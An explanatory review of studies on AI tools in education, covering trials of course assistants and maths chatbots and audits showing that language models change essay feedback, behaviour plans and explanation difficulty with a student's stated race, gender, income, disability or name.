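Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant displaced other learning activities. In the same-course comparison, students with access viewed fewer course pages (by 0.37 SD), were active on fewer days (0.51 SD) and took part in fewer online activities (0.90 SD). The falls were similar across all courses. They expected some decline in page views, because a student who asks the assistant about a deadline doesn't need to look it up. They worry more about the fall in participation, which covers quizzes, assignments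 and discussion posts. In surveys, students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions about the course.

The idea that the assistant displaced participation has the same problem as the idea that it lowered grades. If 15 percent of students accounted for the whole 0.90 SD fall in average participation, each would have had to reduce theirs by 6 SD. Participation also depends on how many quizzes and discussions an instructor sets. Instructors with the assistant may have set fewer, either because they relied on the tool or for reasons unrelated to it.

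Universities can add AI to courses without lowering results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed the AI tools they thought would best help their own students. Learning improved, while activity on the course websites stayed the same. Maryland's instructors instead received a ready-made tool and mostly kept its default setting. The two trials differed in too many other ways to show that this explains their different results.

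### Who used the assistant and who lost

The clearest difference was between first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, and other students. First-generation students' estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large, both in the same-course comparison and across all courses. The two samples overlap, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Harsh marking is less likely to distort this comparison than the average effect, because first-generation students and their classmates had the same instructors. Harsh marking would lower both groups' grades and largely cancel out. But a hard exam can also widen the gap between students with weaker and stronger preparation. If the classes with the assistant happened to have harder exams, first-generation students would seem to lose more from the assistant even if it had no effect. Liu and colleagues write only of a "potentially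 unequal impact", which is as much as the evidence supports.

They found limited evidence of other differences in how the assistant affected learning or behaviour, and they highlight none by gender, race or earlier grades. But the trial had only 30 instructors, so it could have missed substantial differences. It is even less informative about types of course, because the instructors were spread across science and technology, social sciences, humanities and education. That leaves an average of seven or eight per field, only half of them with the assistant.

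Hispanic students were more likely to use the assistant than white students. Students with better high-school grades were generally less likely to use it than those in the bottom quarter, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. In the Stanford trials of a reading program, by contrast, stronger readers tended to be the ones who logged on. An assistant that answers directly may appeal more to a struggling student than one that replies with another question.

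### Better practice and worse exams in Turkey

An earlier experiment provides much better evidence that AI can replace a student's own effort. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students practised problems and then took an exam without help.

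Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window for OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. The table shows average scores, scaled so that the classes without AI score 100.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

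Students with GPT Base did much better in practice than students without AI, but worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that they used it as a "crutch". Students with GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm but showed no clear gain in the exam, even though their practice scores more than doubled. Practice scores were therefore a very poor guide to exam results for both tools.

Besides giving hints, GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes, both supplied by the researchers. GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and was right only about half the time, so some of the harm may have come from wrong answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones rarely fail at school maths. That removes one source of harm but makes copying an answer more rewarding.

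These results are averages, so they do not show whether weaker or stronger students lost more. Weaker students had more to gain from copying during practice, and it may have harmed their learning more. But students who could not have solved a problem alone may have missed little useful practice by copying.

### Whether the heaviest users lose most

Comparing heavy users with light users would not show that the students who rely most on AI lose most and are mainly those who were already behind, as the Turkey and Maryland studies might suggest. If failing students turn to an assistant shortly before an exam, heavy users will get low grades even if the assistant is harmless or helps a little.

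A convincing test would need a record of how each student used AI, including tools from outside the school, and an exam taken without AI. Something other than the students' own choices would also have to change how much they relied on AI. For example, researchers could randomly vary how many full solutions a student may request each week, then check whether scores fall as the limit rises and whether they fall faster for weaker students.

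Neither trial meets these conditions. Liu and colleagues have records of use and grades, but students decided how much to use the assistant. Bastani and colleagues randomised the kind of help and gave an unaided exam, which shows that unrestricted help can do harm on average. But students within each group still chose how much to rely on the help.

The Maryland data allow a rough check of whether relying on the assistant caused the losses. If it did, groups that used the assistant more should have lost more. Hispanic students and students with low high-school grades used it more, but Liu and colleagues do not report larger losses for them. They report larger losses for first-generation students, but do not report that these students used the assistant more. This is slight evidence against reliance on the assistant as the cause, although the estimates are imprecise and students may have relied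 more on ChatGPT than on the university's assistant.

One experiment that did randomise access suggests the opposite. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor freely, and some had to read on their own before using the tutor. Students with free access did better than those who had to read first. According to a summary, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, the benefits were concentrated among students who knew little about the subject but were good at managing their own study. Knowing little beforehand was therefore not a handicap in itself. But these students had one short task and a reason to learn the material, unlike many students doing homework.

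What students ask AI to do may matter more than how much they use it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them without it. Access to AI raised immediate test scores by 0.27 SD in the July version of the paper. A week later, the gain remained for students who had used AI as a tutor but had faded for those who had let it write for them. The researchers randomised access to AI but not how students used it, so those who delegated the writing may simply have cared less about the topic. Gains also tended to be larger among higher-ability students, which again suggests that AI may widen gaps without making weaker students worse off.

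A one-week study may be too short to detect losses. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months as some of them began using AI. They compared score changes among students who had started using it with those among students who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18 percent and homework took 30 percent less time, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months. The pattern resembles the one in Turkey, on a much larger scale. However, nobody assigned these students to use AI. Some might have started using it to get homework done because they had lost interest in school, and their exam scores would probably have fallen anyway.

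## Writing feedback that changes with the student's stated identity

The trials in the previous sections could not show whether a tutor gave some students worse help than others, because every student brought different questions and mistakes to it. An audit avoids this problem. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four language models for feedback on the same 600 school essays, changing only one sentence about the writer (*Marked Pedagogies*). Depending on that sentence, the feedback focused more on grammar, argument or encouragement, often matching familiar stereotypes.

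### Thirteen prompts for each essay

The essays came from American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. Half were letters to a principal about whether schools should require community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. Every prompt instructed the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on particular passages to "best address the student's needs". The baseline prompt contained only these instructions, while twelve others each added one of the descriptions below.

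| Attribute | Description | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Does not meet academic standards | Exceeds academic standards |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, Hispanic or Asian | White |
| Gender | Female | Male |
| Motivation | Unmotivated | Motivated |
| Language | English language learner | Baseline |
| Disability | Learning disability | Baseline |

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, so the study produced 31,200 sets of feedback.

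A prompt that asks for feedback suited to the student's needs and then states the student's race implies that race is one of those needs. The study is therefore a good test of tools that pass a student's profile to the model to personalise its feedback. It is weaker evidence about tools in which race comes up by accident. Tan and colleagues point out that most companies do not disclose what they put in their prompts, so a school may not know which kind of tool it has.

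### Finding the distinctive words

The researchers wanted to know which words were unusually common under each description. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used American politicians' speeches about abortion to show that the obvious methods work badly. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's produced lists headed by "to" and "the", because very common words vary most in absolute terms. Dividing the rates favoured rare words, even uninformative ones such as "April", which Republicans used at 7.4 times the Democrats' rate.

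Their solution, which Tan and colleagues adopted, compares the odds of a word in two sets of text, after adding some extra occurrences to both. These extra counts are called a prior, and they stop a handful of chance occurrences from looking important. The method then divides the result by its uncertainty:

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a))

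y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in each set, a is the extra count for this word, and A is the sum of the extra counts for all words. δ is the difference in log-odds, and a z above 1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

In an invented example, two sets of feedback contain 10,000 words each, one for students described as Black and one for students described as white. Each word's extra count is its total across both sets, so A is 20,000.

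| Word | Count, Black | Count, white | Counts with the prior | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence | 400 | 350 | 1,150 and 1,100 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| powerful | 60 | 20 | 140 and 100 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| heritage | 3 | 0 | 6 and 3 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

Only "powerful" shows a significant difference, although "sentence" has the largest difference in counts and "heritage" has the largest difference in log-odds. Without the prior, the odds ratio for "heritage" would be infinite.

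Tan and colleagues ran this comparison separately for each model. They ignored words that belonged to the essay topics, such as "alien", and words that occurred fewer than 30 times. For each description, they then listed up to 20 of the most distinctive words that were significant in more than one model.

### What changed with each description

When an essay was described as the work of a student who fell short of academic standards, the models gave short corrections of spelling and grammar, with words such as "should", "avoid" and "unclear". They called the same essays "compelling" more often when the writer was described as a high achiever, and suggested ways to develop the argument, typically beginning with "consider".

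For English learners, the feedback focused on spelling, verb tenses, plurals and vocabulary. Words such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" appeared less often. For students with a learning disability, the models proposed shorter and simpler sentences in a chatty tone full of "let's" and "we", and wrote less about analysis.

The models' feedback for Black students focused on personal experience, social change and leadership. One comment from GPT-4o began, "Your personal story is powerful!" Feedback for Hispanic students combined family and culture with corrections of their English, much like the feedback for English learners, although the prompt did not mention language. Feedback for Asian students stressed respect and education. GPT-4o also gave different reasons for capitalising "I". The reason given to a Hispanic student was that formal English requires it, while the reason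 given to an Asian student was that it shows self-respect.

White students were more often advised to leave themselves out of the essay and rely on evidence from the article. That is nearly the opposite of the advice to write about one's background, and a teacher who marks for evidence would reward only the students who used the article.

The models' feedback to girls was more personal and encouraged them to show empathy. The smaller Llama model wrote, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" Boys received more comments about evidence and reasoning. Unmotivated students received cheerful encouragement, while motivated students received more precise criticism of their structure and wording.

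Tan and colleagues measured the size of these shifts using what they call concentration, the percentage of words in a piece of feedback that appear on the list for a given description, excluding common function words and topic words. The next table adds their estimated changes to the baseline averages.

| List of distinctive words | Baseline | With that description | With the opposite or white |
|---|---|---|---|
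| Low achievement | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% |
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | – |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | – |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% |

Describing a student as Black nearly tripled the share of words from the list for Black students, but only from about 1% to 3%. Gender had the smallest effect. The baseline feedback, given with no description of the student, was closer to what low achievers received than to what high achievers received, which made it rather discouraging. Tan made the same point to The Hechinger Report.

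All the increases are statistically significant, but this adds little evidence because the researchers counted the words in the same feedback they had used to make the lists. Words chosen because they are common in feedback for girls will turn up more often in that feedback. Drawing the lists from feedback on half of the essays and counting words in feedback on the other half would have avoided the problem. The sizes of the increases are more useful than the significance tests, though they may be slightly too large for the same reason.

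The patterns for race and gender also depended more on the essay topic. When Tan and colleagues analysed the two topics separately, 63 to 72 percent of the top words for achievement, motivation, language and disability matched across topics, but only 24 to 38 percent did for race and gender. They found that many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms. Still, a letter about community service gives a model more chances to mention family or leadership than an essay about Mars does, and a lab report might give it even fewer.

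### Praise in place of criticism

Tan and colleagues describe two biases. Positive feedback bias means giving one group more praise than another for equal work, and feedback withholding bias means giving one group less substantive criticism. The two often occur together, but a marker can praise two writers equally and still give one of them less criticism.

Psychologists first documented this pattern in people. In *Feedback to minorities* (Harber, 1998), white undergraduates commented less critically on a fellow student's essay when they were led to believe the writer was Black rather than white. Harber, Gorman and colleagues (2012) later tested schoolteachers in *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*. According to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*, the study's 113 white teachers worked in two public school districts,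 and the results indicate that Black and Latino students may get less critical feedback than white students. Nishen and Kessels (2022) suggest that American teachers may be more lenient because they worry about being prejudiced or seeming so.

That explanation cannot apply directly to a language model, which has no reputation to protect. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models reproduce biases in the human writing they were trained on. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The prompt's instruction to address the student's needs may also have contributed.

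The word lists support the claim of bias better for some groups than for others. Feedback to Black students used "great" and "excellent" more often than feedback to white students, and "unclear", "correct" and "avoid" less often. Tan and colleagues say that Hispanic students also received more praise, but the Hispanic list contains hardly any words of praise. English learners and low achievers received more correction and less comment on their ideas.

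Word frequencies also can't establish that the models withheld criticism. If a model adds two sentences about culture to otherwise unchanged feedback, "evidence" makes up a smaller share of the words even though the student receives the same criticism. Testing for withheld criticism would require counting the weaknesses that each version of the feedback points out.

If they did withhold criticism, students who didn't know that an argument was weak would not fix it. Warm comments may persuade a student that the essay is finished, and the weakness is then discovered in an exam, when it is too late to revise. Praise for mediocre work can also suggest that the teacher expects no better. Harber argued that missing criticism may contribute to the achievement gap between white and minority students in the United States.

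But criticism can also discourage a hesitant writer from revising at all, and no students read the feedback in Tan and colleagues' study. A trial could randomly assign students feedback written for different student descriptions, then have graders mark the revised essays without knowing which version each student received. That would show whether the extra warmth helps or harms, and for whom.

### When the model has only a name

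Many teachers would leave a student's name on an essay, though few would type the student's race into a writing tool. So Tan and colleagues repeated the test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of descriptions. Black names raised the share of words from the list for Black students, and names that were not white or not male slightly raised the shares from the learning-disability and unmotivated lists. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of explicit descriptions.

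The true characteristics of the student or the essay also mattered less than explicit descriptions, which often had about ten times the effect. Anything the models inferred from the writing itself therefore seems to have changed the feedback little. A tool that stores a student's name but no profile is probably much safer than one that stores a full record, though not entirely safe. Its makers could reduce the remaining risk with little effort by removing the name before the essay reaches the model and putting it back in the finished feedback.

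A name can be a stronger cue than an explicit description, however. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tutors on school maths, physics and chemistry, with another language model playing the student. Responses from the smaller Llama model, which Tan and colleagues also used, barely changed with explicit descriptions but changed strongly with names in physics. GPT-5 mini's responses changed less with names than with descriptions. A company would have to test its own model to know which cue has more effect.

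### Newer models

Tan and colleagues tested four models, all from 2024 or earlier, and argue that larger or better models will not solve the problem by themselves. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on models released in 2026, but two studies of models from 2025 give some idea of what a repeat might find.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) examined only gender, again with 600 essays. The prompts described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. The researchers then converted each piece of feedback into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the versions were. The difference between John and Emily was very large for a small Llama model, medium for GPT-4o mini and small for GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no difference.

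This suggests that newer models react less to a stated gender, but a distance in meaning is not necessarily a bias. Feedback that greets Emily by name differs from feedback that greets John, even if the advice is the same. In a sample of the texts, Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini tended to offer boys options and give girls instructions. On their measure of supportive wording, though, feedback to boys scored 28, to girls 27.1 and to Alex, whose gender was unspecified, 25.5, so the scores for boys and girls were closer to each other than to Alex's.

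They also swapped gendered words inside the essays without describing the writer. Changing male words to female ones altered the feedback from all six models, while the reverse change had no clear effect. Such swaps also change the essay's content, for instance by turning cowboys into cowgirls, so some change in the feedback is reasonable, but it is harder to explain why only one direction had a clear effect.

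Zhao and colleagues covered more attributes and found the largest differences for first language and immigration, including in GPT-5 mini, while gender and family income mattered less. Their main scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistently tutoring differed between two student descriptions, but not which student got the better tutoring. GPT-5 mini scored 0.21 for first language in physics. Chance alone would typically produce at least 0.07 with the 150 physics questions used, so 0.21 is well above noise, although the researchers' threshold of 0.10 for a meaningful difference is close to it. The most capable tutors were not the fairest, which supports Tan and colleagues' doubt that improving general ability will remove the problem.

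### Behaviour plans that differed by name

In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, published an assessment of four AI assistants for teachers. Its researchers asked two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, for plans to manage a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They made the same request 50 times with names associated with white people and 50 times with names associated with Black people, half of them male and half female.

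AI teacher tools wrote more punitive behavior plans for students with Black-sounding names, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). Gemini's plan for Annie recommended calm, non-escalating responses and consistent encouragement. Its plan for Lakeesha called for "immediate" responses to aggression. Kareem's plan did not say how to respond to aggression and offered no encouragement. Chalkbeat gives these examples but no count of how often the plans differed, so the size of the bias is difficult to judge.

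Names seem to have affected the behaviour plans more than the essay feedback. This may be because an essay gives a model several hundred words of the student's own work to respond to, while a short request for a behaviour plan contains little besides the problem and the name. Black students received more praise for their essays but harsher behaviour plans, and both fit stereotypes people hold.

Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat they could not reproduce the results. Google nonetheless removed the shortcut for generating behaviour strategies from Google Classroom while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already warned users about bias and told them not to enter students' names. On its website, MagicSchool acknowledges that its AI features may perform differently across groups.

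Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said that the plans for Black students looked good when he read them one at a time, and that the differences appeared only when he compared the whole sample (Prothero, 2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*). This weakens the usual safeguard of having teachers check AI feedback before students see it, which Tan also recommends. A teacher can spot a bad comment but will rarely notice that a useful one is missing. Companies and school districts can find such patterns more easily by running the same request many times with different names.

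### Adaptation and stereotype

Some of these changes could be good teaching. An English learner may not understand a comment about a "nuanced counterargument", and a sensible teacher would put it more simply. Correcting a verb tense may also help a student who is still learning tenses more than a native speaker who made a slip. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback to students' differences may be better than ignoring them.

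Writing feedback can also adapt to a need or to an identity, a distinction described in the first section. English-learner status is some evidence of which words a student can read, but being Hispanic is much weaker evidence, because many Hispanic Americans grew up speaking English. Even a label that refers to a need can be too vague. "Learning disability", for example, covers difficulties with reading, writing or arithmetic, so it does not show that a student needs shorter sentences.

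Even when a description of the student is relevant, the feedback should still make the same points, though it may explain them differently. An English learner whose essay ignores the other side of the argument needs to be told so as much as any other student, in words they can follow. One could check a tool by comparing the weaknesses it identifies with and without the description. Extra help with verbs would be a reasonable addition, but if the tool no longer mentions the missing counterargument, it is applying a lower standard to that student. An audit of explanations and difficulty levels needs a similar check.

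Torney told Prothero that easier texts sometimes help struggling readers, but that a student who reads only easier texts for a whole year will not progress to grade level. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to tell the software about students' learning needs, but not to use it to generate behaviour plans.

Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, argues that a good teacher adapts to an individual, whereas a model applies the same pattern to everyone with the same label. This contrast is fair for a teacher who knows the student well, but the people in Harber's experiments also relied on a label because they were commenting on strangers' work, and a teacher with 150 essays to mark may not do much better. A biased model can reach far more students than a biased teacher, but it is also easier to test and correct. For example,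 a company can stop sending the model students' race, which a teacher cannot easily forget.

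## Explanations that change with the student's background: audits in India and the United States

Language models change their explanations of maths and science with the student's background, much as they change their feedback on essays. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain the same problems to invented students in India and the United States. Rich students at famous colleges tended to get more complex text than poor or disabled students. Most single attributes changed the reading level by less than one school grade, but the gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grades. Three other audits support some of these findings, but their results conflict on which students the models treat differently. None of the four audits measured whether any students learned less.

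### The invented students

Each profile combined seven or eight attributes.

| Attribute | Indian profiles | American profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Caste or race | General, Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe | White, Asian, Black, Hispanic, part Hispanic, Native American |
| College | IIT, NIT, state government, private | Ivy League, state flagship, historically Black, community, private |
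| Area | Big city, smaller city, rural | Urban, suburban, rural |
| School | Taught in English or in Hindi or a regional language; one of three exam boards | Public, private, charter |
| Income | High, middle, low | High, middle, low |
| Gender | Male, female, non-binary | Male, female, non-binary |
| Disability | Yes, no | Yes, no |

The Indian government uses these caste categories to reserve places at public engineering colleges, of which the IITs (Indian Institutes of Technology) are the most prestigious. The attributes allow 5,184 Indian and 4,860 American combinations, and the researchers sampled 100 of each. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS 20B, and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, all of which are now old. Half of the test material came from MATH, a standard set of competition maths problems, and half from the Joint Entrance Examination (JEE), which Indian students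 take to get into engineering colleges.

The models had two tasks. In one, a model saw five maths problems with worked solutions, ranging from easy to hard, and picked the one that best suited the student. In the other, it wrote its own explanation. Both prompts asked for something appropriate to "the student's experience and prior knowledge", but the student's profile contained no marks or past answers, so the model had to guess both from the student's background. A tutor in a real lesson could look at the student's work or ask a question first.

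### What a reading level measures

Gupta and colleagues scored the written explanations with three readability formulas and averaged the results. Each formula estimates the American school grade a reader would need to have reached. The best known is Flesch–Kincaid:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Text with 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 9.1, which suits a reader aged about 14. The other two formulas work similarly but count long words or letters. A half-grade difference in the average of the three scores is equivalent to sentences being one or two words longer.

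The readability formulas work better on ordinary prose than on equations. Some explanations scored above 30, higher than any real school grade, probably because the formulas treated a run of equations as one very long sentence. The formulas also can't detect mistakes. In one published example, Qwen explained an electric circuit to two male students. The explanation for a rich, non-disabled IIT student from a big city scored 18.7 and assumed knowledge of complex numbers and calculus. The one for a poor, disabled student from a rural Scheduled Tribe background scored 8.4 and used its permitted length on basics, starting with what a lamp and a capacitor do.

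The harder explanation wrongly subtracts the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. In an alternating-current circuit, the lamp and capacitor voltages peak at different times, so the right figure is about 173. The explanation still reaches the correct final answer by another route, but a student who copied the method would get the next problem wrong. Gupta and colleagues say disadvantaged students receive "lower-quality outputs", but they measured only complexity and accept that they cannot say which level is best for teaching.

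This pair is also far from typical. Its gap of 10.2 grades is four times the largest gap between profiles that the researchers report (2.55).

### Adding up one profile

Suppose GPT-4o mini explains JEE problems to two Indian students. One has a high income, lives in a big city, attends an IIT and has no disability. The other has a low income, lives in a rural area, attends a state government college and has a disability. The table shows the average effect of each difference by itself. The income figure comes from published averages, and the others are converted from the researchers' standardised differences.

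| Difference | Change in reading level (grades) |
|---|---|
| Low instead of high income | −0.43 |
| State government college instead of IIT | −0.34 |
| Rural area instead of big city | −0.30 |
| Disability | −0.50 |
| Scheduled Caste instead of General category | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.57 |

Gupta and colleagues argue that disadvantages reinforce each other, so the second student's penalty is larger than the 1.57 grades found by adding the separate effects. Students with a high income at an IIT got text at grade 11.26, and students with a low income at a state college got text at grade 10.11. This gap of 1.15 is larger than the 0.77 found by adding the separate effects of income and college. With all the attributes combined, the gap between the most and least privileged profiles is 2.55, also well above 1.57.

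Some of that excess may be chance. In a sample of 100 profiles, only about ten would combine an IIT with a high income, and those ten may have differed from the comparison group in disability or location too. Picking out extreme profiles also exaggerates gaps. GPT-4o mini's scores on JEE problems had a standard deviation of 2.0 grades, and each profile's average rests on 50 explanations. If the model treated 100 profiles exactly alike, the highest and lowest averages could still lie up to 1.4 grades apart. (The true figure would be lower, because every profile got the same problems.)

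The combined effects are also less tidy than the paper's title implies. Disability lowered the reading level by 1.06 grades for Scheduled Tribe students, which fits the argument. But the drop was 0.74 grades for General-category students and only 0.54 for Scheduled Caste students, who are much more disadvantaged than the General category. The evidence that penalties accumulate is good, and stronger than the evidence that they multiply.

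### Which attributes mattered

Income had the most consistent effect, appearing in all four models and both countries. The effect was largest when Qwen played the student and picked its own problem. It picked problems nearly one level harder on a five-level scale when playing a rich Indian student than when playing a poor one. Qwen's output also varied the most with the American college a student attended, and it wrote for Ivy League students at about one grade level above its average.

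College is a more defensible reason than income to change an explanation. An IIT student has passed the JEE, so a tutor could reasonably expect more on JEE problems. But disability and poverty still lowered the level of the explanations given to students at elite colleges. Disabled students at IITs got text 0.68 grades simpler than other IIT students did. In some American comparisons, poor rural students at Ivy League universities got text up to 1.04 grades simpler than rich urban students at community colleges did.

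Gupta and colleagues call the language of schooling the strongest influence in India. They write that all of the most complex explanations from Qwen and GPT-4o went to students taught in English. But in their own list, Qwen's two most complex explanations were for students taught in Hindi or a regional language. On average, three of the models did give those students simpler text, but the difference was less than one grade level and was not significant for GPT-4o.

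Caste and race alone usually made no significant difference. For GPT-4o mini on JEE problems, the estimated gap between General and Scheduled Caste students was zero. Each group had well over 1,000 explanations, so a gap as large as the one for income would almost certainly have been detected. Race did make a difference in some cases. For example, GPT-4o gave simpler maths explanations to students described as part Hispanic than to white students. Overall, 209 of the 928 comparisons between groups were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

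A tool could still disadvantage lower-caste students even if caste itself did not affect its output. The researchers chose the attributes for each profile, but in India caste, income and schooling tend to be correlated. A tutor that simplifies its text for poor students would therefore do so more often for lower-caste students.

### Choosing a text and writing one

Gupta and colleagues took their two tasks from an earlier audit, *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024). Weissburg, Anand and colleagues tested nine models in that audit, concentrating on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They described students by one characteristic at a time, from a list of 27 covering race, gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. The ranking task used more than 17,000 texts on subjects from maths to politics. Some came from a video series in which experts explain one idea at five levels,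 from child to specialist, and some from a news site for people learning English.

The researchers summarised the results with two measures, both based on standardised scores. A group's score is its average minus the average of the related groups, divided by a measure of spread. Mean Absolute Bias is the average size of these scores, ignoring their signs. Maximum Difference Bias is the highest score minus the lowest. For example, if poor, middle-income and rich students get text at grades 9, 10 and 11, and the spread is 2, the scores are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Mean Absolute Bias is then 0.33 and Maximum Difference Bias is 1.

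Read literally, the published formula uses the spread of the group averages. Averages of 9.9, 10 and 10.1 would then produce the same scores as 9, 10 and 11, so a trivial gap would look as serious as a large one. Using the spread of the individual scores would avoid this, and the researchers may have done so. Neither measure shows whether poor or rich students got the harder text.

On these measures, bias was greatest for income and disability, and smallest for gender and race. The direction of the bias depended on the task. When GPT-4o chose among existing news articles, it gave harder ones to physically disabled and neurodivergent students than to others, and harder ones to male than to female students. When it wrote its own explanations, it did the opposite in both cases. Gemini and Llama also tended to go against common stereotypes when choosing texts. Weissburg and colleagues count bias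 in either direction as harmful, because a text can be too hard or too easy.

The researchers found a weakness in the choosing task. They had included students described only as beginner, average or expert, to check that the models matched difficulty to ability. The texts the models wrote became harder in that order, but when choosing texts, many models gave experts easier ones than expected. If a model picks an easy text for an expert, its choice of a hard text for a disabled student may reveal little about its assumptions about disabled students. The writing results deserve more weight, and they agree with Gupta and colleagues' finding that disability leads to simpler text.

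### Tutors in conversation

A single explanation shows little about how a tutor responds to a student's mistakes. In EduFair-Bench, the test described in the previous section, Zhao and colleagues had five AI tutors talk with a simulated student for up to ten turns. The tutor's prompt included the student's school grade and one fact about gender, immigration, first language or family income. The student's prompt omitted that fact, so only the tutor had a reason to behave differently.

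Another language model judged whether the tutor, in each turn, found the student's mistake, held back the answer, broke the problem into steps, offered a usable next step and corrected the student in a suitable tone. Three researchers labelled 180 turns as a check, and the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

For each kind of behaviour, Zhao and colleagues compared the two conversations about the same question. They ranked the questions by how much the tutoring differed, then added up the ranks favouring each student:

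r = (W₁ − W₂) / (W₁ + W₂)

W₁ is the sum of ranks favouring the first student, and W₂ is the sum favouring the second. If 60 percent of the combined sum favours one student, the absolute value of r is 0.20. GPT-5 mini's average of 0.21 for first language in physics therefore corresponds to a split of about 60 to 40.

In maths, the students' descriptions mostly affected how the tutors broke problems into steps and suggested what to do next. In physics and chemistry, they mostly affected the tone of corrections. Family income was one of the strongest influences in the two audits of explanations, but not in the study by Zhao and colleagues. This may be because the tutors in that study were given the student's grade and answers, so they relied less on income to estimate ability. This is a guess, because the study also tested only three levels of income and no disabilities, and scored quite different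 things from the audits.

In another version of the test, the tutor's prompt sometimes gave the wrong gender for the simulated student. The gender difference in tutoring was larger with the wrong gender in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. For GPT-5 mini in physics, the difference rose from 0.165 to 0.290. An error in a school record, or a tutor's wrong guess from a name, might have a similar effect.

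### A commercial tutor on different models

Companies can run the same tutor on different models, and the choice affects how well students are likely to do. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, using LiveHint AI, which guides students through maths problems from Carnegie Learning, an American publisher of maths software. The company's director of AI engineering described the study in *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025), a post on the website of Digital Promise, an organisation that certifies educational products.

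The researchers sent the tutor messages from simulated students and changed small details. A student might add "I am Spanish", write in Indian instead of American English, or use slang and make typing errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch to Spanish for the student who mentioned being Spanish. It also tended to explain more and use simpler language when a message contained slang or errors. The post comes from the company that sells the tutor and doesn't give figures for the size of these differences.

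The study's method is closer to ordinary use than a prompt that lists a student's caste and income, because students often make typing errors but rarely tell a maths tutor their income. A student who types quickly or carelessly may still understand algebra well, so typing errors alone are a poor reason to use simpler language.

### Agreement and disagreement

The next table compares the three audits that published results by group.

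| Attribute | Gupta and colleagues | Weissburg and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Simpler text for poor students in all models | Among the largest differences | Smaller differences |
| Disability | Simpler text in most models, harder in one | Large differences; direction depends on the task | Not tested |
| Language | Simpler text for students not taught in English, in three models | Not tested | Among the largest differences |
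| Gender | Mostly not significant | Among the smallest differences | Smaller differences |
| Race or caste | Mostly not significant | Among the smallest differences | Tested only through names |

The audits agree most about gender, which made relatively little difference in all three. The essay audit by Tan and colleagues also found its smallest effect for gender, although race clearly changed the content of the feedback in that audit. Reading level does not measure whether feedback mentions heritage or leadership, so a small gap in reading level does not show that two students got the same lesson.

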